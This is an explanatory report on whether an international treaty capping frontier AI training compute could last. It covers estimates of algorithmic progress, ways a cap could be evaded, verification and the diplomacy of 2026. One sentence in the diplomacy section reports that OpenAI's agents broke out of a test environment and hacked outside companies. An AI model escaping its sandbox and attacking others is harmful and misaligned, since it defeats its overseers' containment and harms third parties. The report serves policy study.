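# Can an international treaty limiting frontier AI training runs last, and what could follow it?

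## What a training-run treaty would limit, and what it would mean for it to last

A training-run treaty would be an agreement among states to forbid anyone from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Its advocates want to prevent, or at least postpone, superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive work. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, but research groups have published drafts. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow AI development.

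Drafters choose to limit computation rather than capabilities because inspectors can count computation. Training requires chips, buildings and electricity, but nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

### Training, inference and the chips they need

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set most of them in pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, and computers adjust the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Post-training turns the model into a usable product. Developers show it worked examples, then have it attempt problems in mathematics, programming or office work many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Running the model is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the finished weights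 can do it.

The measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. (Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and then only that part counts.) A model of one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the usual yardstick of computing capacity, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would need some 9,500 years for the job; 35,000 chips would need about 100 days.

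Running the same model takes far less hardware. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of two standard servers with eight H100s each. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours halting the race to superintelligence.

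Treaty proposals rest on this gap. A cluster of 35,000 H100s draws about 50 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town, and satellites, grid records and purchase records can all help reveal it. The chips are also scarce. A small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If one per cent of the world's stock is enough for a large secret run, tracking the other 99 per cent would not prevent one.

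Another reason to act at the training stage is that nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a trained model is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many machines, and a terabyte of weights is easy to duplicate. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well, down to clusters of a few chips.

### Three things a treaty can limit

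States could limit the size of training runs, research into algorithms, or the making and holding of chips. Each has an obvious gap if it stands alone:

- **Training runs.** Under a training compute cap, a legal ceiling on the FLOP that may go into one model, better methods bring the forbidden capability within the permitted size.
- **Research.** If states restrict only the search for better algorithms, developers can still take the methods they have and scale them up on more and faster chips.
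- **Chips.** If states restrict only hardware, developers can train for longer on the chips they already own, with algorithms that keep improving.

Most serious drafts therefore combine them. Barnett describes a regime where states prohibit runs above a threshold, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onward, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. People could keep using existing models. The design comes from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its research limits are meant to be enforceable because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, can advance the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but leaves open which research the parties should ban.

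Research limits are the least familiar part of the package and probably the hardest to police. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that a treaty might do without them if an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could lower the compute limit to make up for better algorithms. This works for as long as inspectors can find the clusters that matter. Each time the limit falls, the agency has to monitor smaller clusters, and if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, inspection would no longer be practical. Barnett collects estimates of algorithmic progress that run from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and concludes that governments would need some restriction on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Even that may fail if AI systems learn to do the research, since interviews with human scientists would then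 miss much of the work.

### Three senses of "stable"

A treaty can stop working even while all its members remain in it, or it can work well until one of them withdraws. Whether it can last depends on three kinds of stability.

*Technical stability* means that a limit keeps blocking the same capability over time. A fixed cap loses this stability as soon as algorithms improve. Distributed training also undermines a cap by splitting one run across many small sites, each below the size that inspectors watch. Inference scaling does so by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which makes it more capable without further training.

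*Strategic stability* means that no party gains by leaving, whether openly or in secret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, to AI companies, and the model fits states equally well. Everyone would prefer a general slowdown to a general race, yet each party does better by racing, whatever the others do. A treaty has to change those payoffs, chiefly by exposing violations and penalizing them.

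Inspection can expose a covert project, meaning a secret AI programme on undeclared chips, but MIRI's draft concedes that its detection methods do not prevent a state from breaking the rules openly. If a state withdraws openly, the others need to respond within its breakout time, which is how long it would take to reach the forbidden capability. Breakout time is shorter if chips or unused methods have accumulated under the limit, a build-up known as an overhang.

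Whether states keep to the treaty also depends heavily on whether they expect to be able to control superintelligence. If a state expects it to escape anyone's control, winning the race gains it nothing, and its best course is to hold back for as long as the others do. If it expects to control the result, the temptation to defect is as strong as the model suggests. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own industry would probably be worried enough to punish violators, in extreme cases by force. That argument is plausible in the year of signing but weaker fifteen years later, under leaders who did not share the original fear.

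*Political stability* means that governments continue to want the treaty. Their support could weaken if economies come to depend on AI, investors count on its progress, and AI companies lobby with growing resources. Governments may also resist inspectors' requests to see military data centres, though Barnett finds some reassurance in the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Success would also remove the evidence for the policy, because voters would see the treaty's burdens every year but never see the catastrophe it prevented.

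Failures in one kind of stability lead to failures in another. When a dangerous run needs fewer chips, cheating becomes cheaper and easier to hide. If the agency lowers the cap in response, inspections reach further into ordinary business and governments like the treaty less. Some of the damage is harder to repair than the rest, because a new government can readmit inspectors but can't erase knowledge of a training method once it has spread. Barnett classes a refusal of inspections and the influence of AI companies as reversible, but rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

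A stable end state would need all three kinds of stability indefinitely.

### A bridge and its off-ramp

Few of the treaty's supporters promise that much. They tend to present it as temporary, with an "off-ramp", or planned exit, into some other arrangement meant to be safe and lasting. MIRI's draft would keep its restrictions until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The conditions it suggests for lifting them include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

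A training-run treaty can be worth having even if it is temporary, because it can delay permanent losses, above all the creation of a dangerous model that nobody can verifiably delete. Delaying such a loss by ten years gives people ten more years to learn how to avoid it.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use the time and on the state of the world when the treaty ends. If alignment research needs experiments on more capable models than the treaty allows, it may make little progress during those years. If overhang has built up, ending the treaty could bring a faster and less orderly jump in capabilities than the one it prevented. And if nobody can measure whether the conditions for ending the treaty have been met, it may never end, and an arrangement meant to be temporary would have to work as a permanent one. A treaty's expected lifetime therefore means little unless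 it is compared with the time needed to meet its exit conditions.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

On 28 July 2026, AI industry workers released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. They worried that AI would soon take over much of AI research and that progress would outrun human understanding and control. It helped their case that a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

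The statement does not call for a pause or propose a cap. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers, and shows that some signers agree on little. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked reaction. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard, thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The statement is good evidence that people at the frontier want a way to slow development to exist, but not that they would accept any particular one, although some company leaders have since proposed pacing schemes of their own.

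The US government's response so far is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or means of enforcement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It also does not limit how large a model a company may train.

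The Paris Call of 9 November has more governments behind it but is no closer to a cap. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the first signers were nine heads of state or government, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised common methods of evaluation, clearer responsibility for harm and shared warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down their own models, even during training, but each would decide for itself when to use them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signers.

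Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He also asked for "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit sought only common principles that states could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to handle the follow-up.

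A training-run treaty would depend most on the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which have agreed on rather little. At a summit in late September they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thinks this may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In November Trump and Xi Jinping went further and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on the same trip to China, Trump declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

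## A fixed cap on training compute and how fast it loses force

The simplest training-run treaty would ban runs above a fixed amount of compute and put no limits on research or chips. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil put such a ban into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), borrowing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their proposal is a useful test case because it is so simple. Its effect depends almost entirely on where the cap is set and how long it keeps restricting AI capabilities as much as it did at signing.

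### What the 2023 draft forbids

The draft sets two thresholds. Above the "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between the "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence whatever the size of the training run, although the draft has no test for either.

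The cap was strict even for its time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the run used roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twenty times the cap. The ban also covers possession and use, so governments would have had to take GPT-4 off the market.

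The draft has no exemptions, even for armed forces, medical research or existing models. Nor does it exempt the international agency that the parties would negotiate to set up, although the agency's duties would include research on highly powerful systems. The draft does have a loophole that is probably unintended. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading most of a modern run would not count. A one-line change could fix this.

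Revising the threshold is harder. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and the summary of the draft says the thresholds will have to come down as algorithms improve. But the text contains no formula, schedule or voting rule for lowering them. Article VI makes the agency responsible for adjusting the numbers, and lets it lift the cap altogether if it finds compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, however. Until it did, governments would have to negotiate each reduction, and any of them could leave on six months' notice.

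Existing law suggests that such bargains would be uncomfortable. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶ because frontier runs have kept growing. Raising a threshold makes sense if crossing it only triggers paperwork and too many ordinary models have done so. But a ban aimed at a capability has to lower its threshold, against the interests of everyone whose work lies just below it.

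### How long the cap would hold

Suppose that a capability takes *R* FLOP to train today and that better methods divide this requirement by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years the requirement is *R*/*g*ᵗ. If the cap is *C*, developers can reach the capability legally once *R*/*g*ᵗ has fallen to *C*, which happens after

t = ln(k) / ln(g) years, where k = R / C.

The ratio *k* is the safety margin on the day of signing. Because of the logarithms, a stricter cap does little to offset fast progress. Whatever the initial margin, a cap ten times lower adds about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, one year if *g* is 10 and under seven months if *g* is 60.

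A capability that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2025, requires 500 times as much compute as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows (*k* = 500). The cap blocks that capability for 5.7 years at threefold annual progress, 2.7 years at tenfold and 1.5 years at sixtyfold.

The largest runs are bigger by late 2026, though companies do not publish their FLOP counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would take 5 × 10²⁶ to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ in a year. A second estimate comes from the largest known data centre, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, the whole site could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. This is a high estimate, because few companies would give an entire site to one run for so long, and it puts *k*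 at about 5,000 at most.

| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Capability needing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Capability needing 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

Bigger training runs make the cap last longer only if the capability the treaty is meant to prevent needs them. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Transformer reported, because OpenAI had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need. If it needs a hundred times as much as today's largest runs, the cap lasts two years longer at *g* = 10. If a better method could already produce it with a tenth of today's largest run, the cap lasts a year less.

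### Why the estimates of g run from 3 to 60

The threefold figure, the oldest, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model relating how well a language model predicts text to its size, training data and date. The study covers only pre-training. The uncertainty was always large. In Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold around the same central value.

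The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Scher used the estimated training compute of models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he found the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them over time, whose slope is the rate of progress at that level. A weighted average of the slopes gives about sixtyfold a year, so the compute needed halves every two months. The median slope gives sixteenfold a year.

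The median is a better guide than the average because extreme slopes can mislead. The individual slopes in Scher's data range from about twofold a year to 30,000-fold. The largest arose because the first model to score above 45, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of computation, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark about a week later with far less. The line through such points falls steeply, even though no discovery that week had cut the computation needed tenfold. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were driving the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median did not change. Scher's own overall estimate is twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The critic's forecast of the following year's fall at one level of performance works out at about thirteenfold.

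Ho now guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and warns that the guess might change from day to day. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show long trends, so each estimate rests on few data points and relies on statistical assumptions to make up for them. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies were equally good at any given date, which is plainly untrue, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have inflated the estimated growth rate as much as ninefold. There is also little public data on post-training, the source of much of the recent improvement.

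The agreement among several lower estimates is weaker support than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, all threefold or fourfold a year. One measures pre-training, and another is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the efficiency of inference, using the prices that companies charge for running models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

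Part of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach a level with less compute once someone has reached it. Followers know that the level can be reached, may know roughly how the first team did it, and can train on the first model's output. Progress at the frontier means reaching a level nobody has reached, using the compute available and with no model to copy.

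How fast a treaty loses force therefore depends on its aim. If the aim is to stop today's best capabilities from spreading, the catch-up rate applies, and the compute needed to match them can reasonably be expected to fall ten- to twentyfold a year. Scher's data allow a rough check on the 2023 draft, which set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model in the set to score above 20. The compute needed for that level then fell about 8.6-fold a year, which would have brought it under the cap in the autumn of 2024, some eighteen months after GPT-4's release and about a year after the draft. Alibaba's models show a similar fall. Qwen2.5-72B took several times the cap to train. Seven and a half months later, the company had a better model that took about a tenth as much compute, or roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the cap. Developers made these gains when they could learn from larger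 models, which the treaty would have banned, so the gains would presumably have been slower under the treaty.

If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, catch-up rates overstate the danger, because there is no superintelligence to imitate. The lower part of the range, perhaps three- to tenfold, seems more apt. On the table's figures, the cap would then hold for between four and eight years against a capability that needs one of today's largest runs.

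Even that assumes that *g* is the same for runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing important innovations one at a time from small models. Earlier work had put the total gain in pre-training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. In small runs they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even counting innovations they had not tested themselves. Much of the rest depended on scale. Ho gives an example from their experiments, in which replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to frontier models is a long extrapolation. If it holds, some of the measured progress came from building bigger models,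 and *g* might fall once a treaty stopped them from growing.

### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

People often confuse hardware price-performance with algorithmic progress, because both make a given capability cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. But price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

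Cheaper hardware does not change how many operations a run takes. With no algorithmic progress, five years of hardware improvement at that rate would make a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about seven times cheaper, but the run would still use 500 times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms also improve tenfold a year, the cost of reaching the same capability falls about fifteenfold a year. Only the algorithmic gain brings the run closer to the cap, so the hardware rate does not appear in the formula.

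The cost of a training run matters for enforcement because it determines who can afford to cheat. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million and one of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $7 billion. Only a few companies and states could afford the larger run. If a capability costs $7 billion at first and gets fifteen times cheaper each year, a medium-sized firm could afford it in about three years.

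The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is a third falling number, separate from the other two. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that it has fallen thirteenfold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

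That is the price of using a finished model. It falls partly because of better training methods, but also because of smaller models, cheaper chips and competition among sellers. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because the first company to get there can charge a premium until others catch up. Thirteen should not be used for *g* in the formula, even though it lies within the range of estimates. The falling price matters for a treaty because it affects what people can do with models they already have.

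### Lower caps and smaller clusters

Barnett points out that governments have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, and that developers may eventually be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor.

To keep the same margin, the parties would have to divide the cap by *g* every year. The 2023 draft's cap would fall from 10²⁴ to the draft's Danger Threshold of 10²¹ after 6.3 years at threefold progress, three years at tenfold and 1.7 years at sixtyfold. One H100 can perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, so a measure written for a few giant companies would then apply to university departments and hobbyists. The Geneva conference would have had to agree to each reduction.

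Small clusters become a problem sooner than the size of today's data centres suggests. A run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days, or 80 for a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records that in the third quarter of 2026 a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped AI chips with the capacity of 2 million H100s. An evader who diverted one part in 7,000 of those shipments could complete such a run in about 100 days. This matters little as long as a run of that size can produce only harmless models, but once it can produce a dangerous one, inspectors have to account for almost every chip in the world.

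The limiting case is training on a single consumer graphics card. An H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, and a consumer card performs fewer. A capability that takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only one H100-year after about twelve years if the compute required fell threefold a year, five and a half years if it fell tenfold, and three if it fell sixtyfold. These dates are less certain than those for the cap, because they assume a further 400,000-fold improvement at a steady rate, many times the estimated gain in pre-training between 2012 and 2023. A single chip also may not have enough memory to train a capable model at all. But inspection would fail well before that point, because no existing inspectorate could detect a few dozen chips in a rented office.

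### Ways round the cap

Developers can also gain capability without a larger training run, or hide the run. If a technique raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by *m* would, it shortens the life of the cap by ln(*m*)/ln(*g*) years. The higher estimates of *g* already include some of these gains, so adding them again would count them twice.

**Inference scaling.** Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. By one estimate that Ho collected, early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. A gain of that size shortens the time the cap stays effective by about one year at *g* = 10, or two years at *g* = 3.

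Barnett sees a possible safeguard if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, because only large clusters could supply it and inspectors would already be watching those. Scher doubts that cost protects much, citing a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Scher's critic replied that at the limit of what models can do, inference is expensive enough to matter. Both can be right at different times, because the price of a given level of performance falls so quickly. A task that needs a big cluster this year may need a small one in two or three years. Models already run easily on ordinary hardware, and according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

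In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ho recounts that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. The usual FLOP count covers only the student's training, so a model distilled from a very large one could count as a small training run.

Distillation helps a developer match what the teacher model can already do, but it cannot provide capabilities that no model has, so by itself it would not produce superintelligence under a cap. It could bring everyone up to the level of the best model in existence when the treaty is signed. The 2023 draft addresses this by forbidding possession of the teacher models, which few other proposals attempt, but nobody can verify that a state has deleted every copy. Counting the teacher's compute towards the student's total would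 close the loophole in the treaty's text, but inspectors would then have to establish where a developer's training text came from.

Fine-tuning raises a similar counting problem. A developer trains a finished model further on examples of a particular task, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. If the law counts each stage separately, a developer can exceed the cap in total while keeping every stage under it. The 2023 draft refers to the compute required to develop a system but has no rule for adding up stages. Ansari found that existing regimes in the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of telling whether anyone had evaded a threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a run among several sites.

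A developer that splits an over-cap training run among several sites still breaks the cap, because the total compute is the same, but the violation is harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reason that developers prefer one large site as long as big runs are legal, and that a ban would push violators towards many small or medium sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Splitting a run is difficult because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, but researchers are publishing methods that make these exchanges less frequent. Barnett cites one project that pre-trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, among participants who didn't need to trust one another.

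Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors use that same need to communicate by restricting the data that can pass in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 could have fast links inside it and a link to the outside that is fast enough to carry text to and from users but too slow for the updates that training requires. This works only on chips that inspectors can physically reach. For the others, Barnett proposes capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the maximum size of those clusters, having internet providers watch for suspicious traffic, and using ordinary espionage. A competent state could defeat some of these measures.

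Algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute cap harder to enforce. At today's efficiency, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 4,000 hidden sites of 100 H100s each, working for a year, assuming slow connections between sites didn't reduce their output. That many sites would be hard to keep secret. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, reaching the same capability after two years would take 40 sites.

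## Whether algorithms keep improving when computing power is held back

The formula for how long a cap lasts uses a single annual rate of algorithmic progress, *g*. Every estimate of *g* comes from years in which AI companies were buying more chips than ever before, and a treaty would change that. If researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better methods, restricting compute will also slow algorithmic progress, and the cap will last longer than the formula suggests. If they need little compute, or if AI systems take over the research, the cap will last no longer than the formula suggests and may fail sooner.

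Researchers improve algorithms largely by experiment. They propose a change to the network, the data or the training procedure, train small models with and without it, and compare the results. They then test promising changes on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and vice versa. Compute therefore limits how many ideas a laboratory can try and how large a model it can try them on.

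A cap on training runs limits only the size of each experiment. Chips that could have performed one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can instead perform 500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company barred from using them for a giant model would probably use many of them for experiments. A cap alone could even speed up algorithmic research for a while. To reduce the number of experiments, states would have to limit chips or each laboratory's total computing.

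### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used by all the experiments in the original publication and noted how fast the hardware was.

Many of the innovations took very little computation to develop by today's standards. The experiments that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and a single H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which can be checked without training a whole model. Some still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading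 training over a large cluster, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s but hardly any FLOP.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a compute limit would have blocked. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked about half of them, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. Both limits are far stricter than any cap on training runs that governments are likely to agree on, and Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

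The catalogue is biased in both directions. It leaves out the compute used for failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret, so it understates how much compute innovations need. It also overstates the need, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and under a limit they would run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas earlier. The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, so a limit that blocks half of the list might block much more or much less than half of the progress.

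Newer algorithmic innovations take more compute. Among those that used a significant amount, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress. The limits would have to apply to the total compute used in a laboratory's experiments. The 2023 draft also uses 10²⁴ FLOP, but applies it to each model separately, so it would not restrict most of this research.

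### Methods that pay off only at scale

A method that takes little compute to invent may still be hard to recognise as useful in small experiments. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate algorithmic advances that help at any size from those that mainly help with a lot of compute. They tested several of each on small language models of two sizes. The advances expected to help at any size did, and together they were worth up to 3.5 times as much compute. The scale-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and roughly broke even as the models grew, so a researcher with only a few chips might well have discarded them.

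Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct a gain in training efficiency of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, for developers who kept up with the growth in compute. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 per cent of that gain in logarithmic terms. Switching from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold at the scale of 2023, and dividing compute better between model size and training data improved it a further 3.7-fold. Researchers had earlier got that division wrong, partly because they reached it using models that were too small. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout, a decade of progress might have improved efficiency only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

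The paper concludes that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. This inference is reasonable for strict limits on chips but weaker for a cap on training runs. The paper's 2023 scale is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and a cap of 10²⁴ would let researchers test ideas in runs almost 80 times larger. Under such a cap, researchers could miss only the methods whose advantage appears above 10²⁴ FLOP. The benefit of a scale-dependent method grows with the size of the run it replaces, so these methods most reduce the compute needed for the most demanding capabilities, which are the ones the treaty is meant to block.

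The result also changes how the decay would likely proceed. With the size of runs fixed, progress comes from a slow accumulation of small improvements and an occasional new architecture. Sanderson and colleagues are less hopeful about hardware limits for this reason. They expect restrictions to slow language models but not stop them, and they think governments would have to watch the research as well.

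### What happens if compute stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a formal model. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute grew at a steady rate over the same years. The model describes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, by an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

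dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If experiments and training runs expand together, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

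Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model's forecast for agents that can do month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. As a check, the three researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that horizon and compute were related roughly as the theory requires. They do not consider this decisive, because the check covers only two families and the curve flattens somewhat at the top.

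The model's central assumption is that only compute limits research. In the main version, adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. The model can therefore be used to work out what a slowdown would do if compute is the bottleneck, but not to test whether it is.

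The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has a model that also includes labour. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With Kokotajlo's parameters, a default run reached that point in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. A member of the project then reran the model with no growth in compute for training or experiments from the start of 2027. In that run, the Automated Coder arrived in 2039 instead of 2030, and superintelligence took more than five further years instead of sixteen months.

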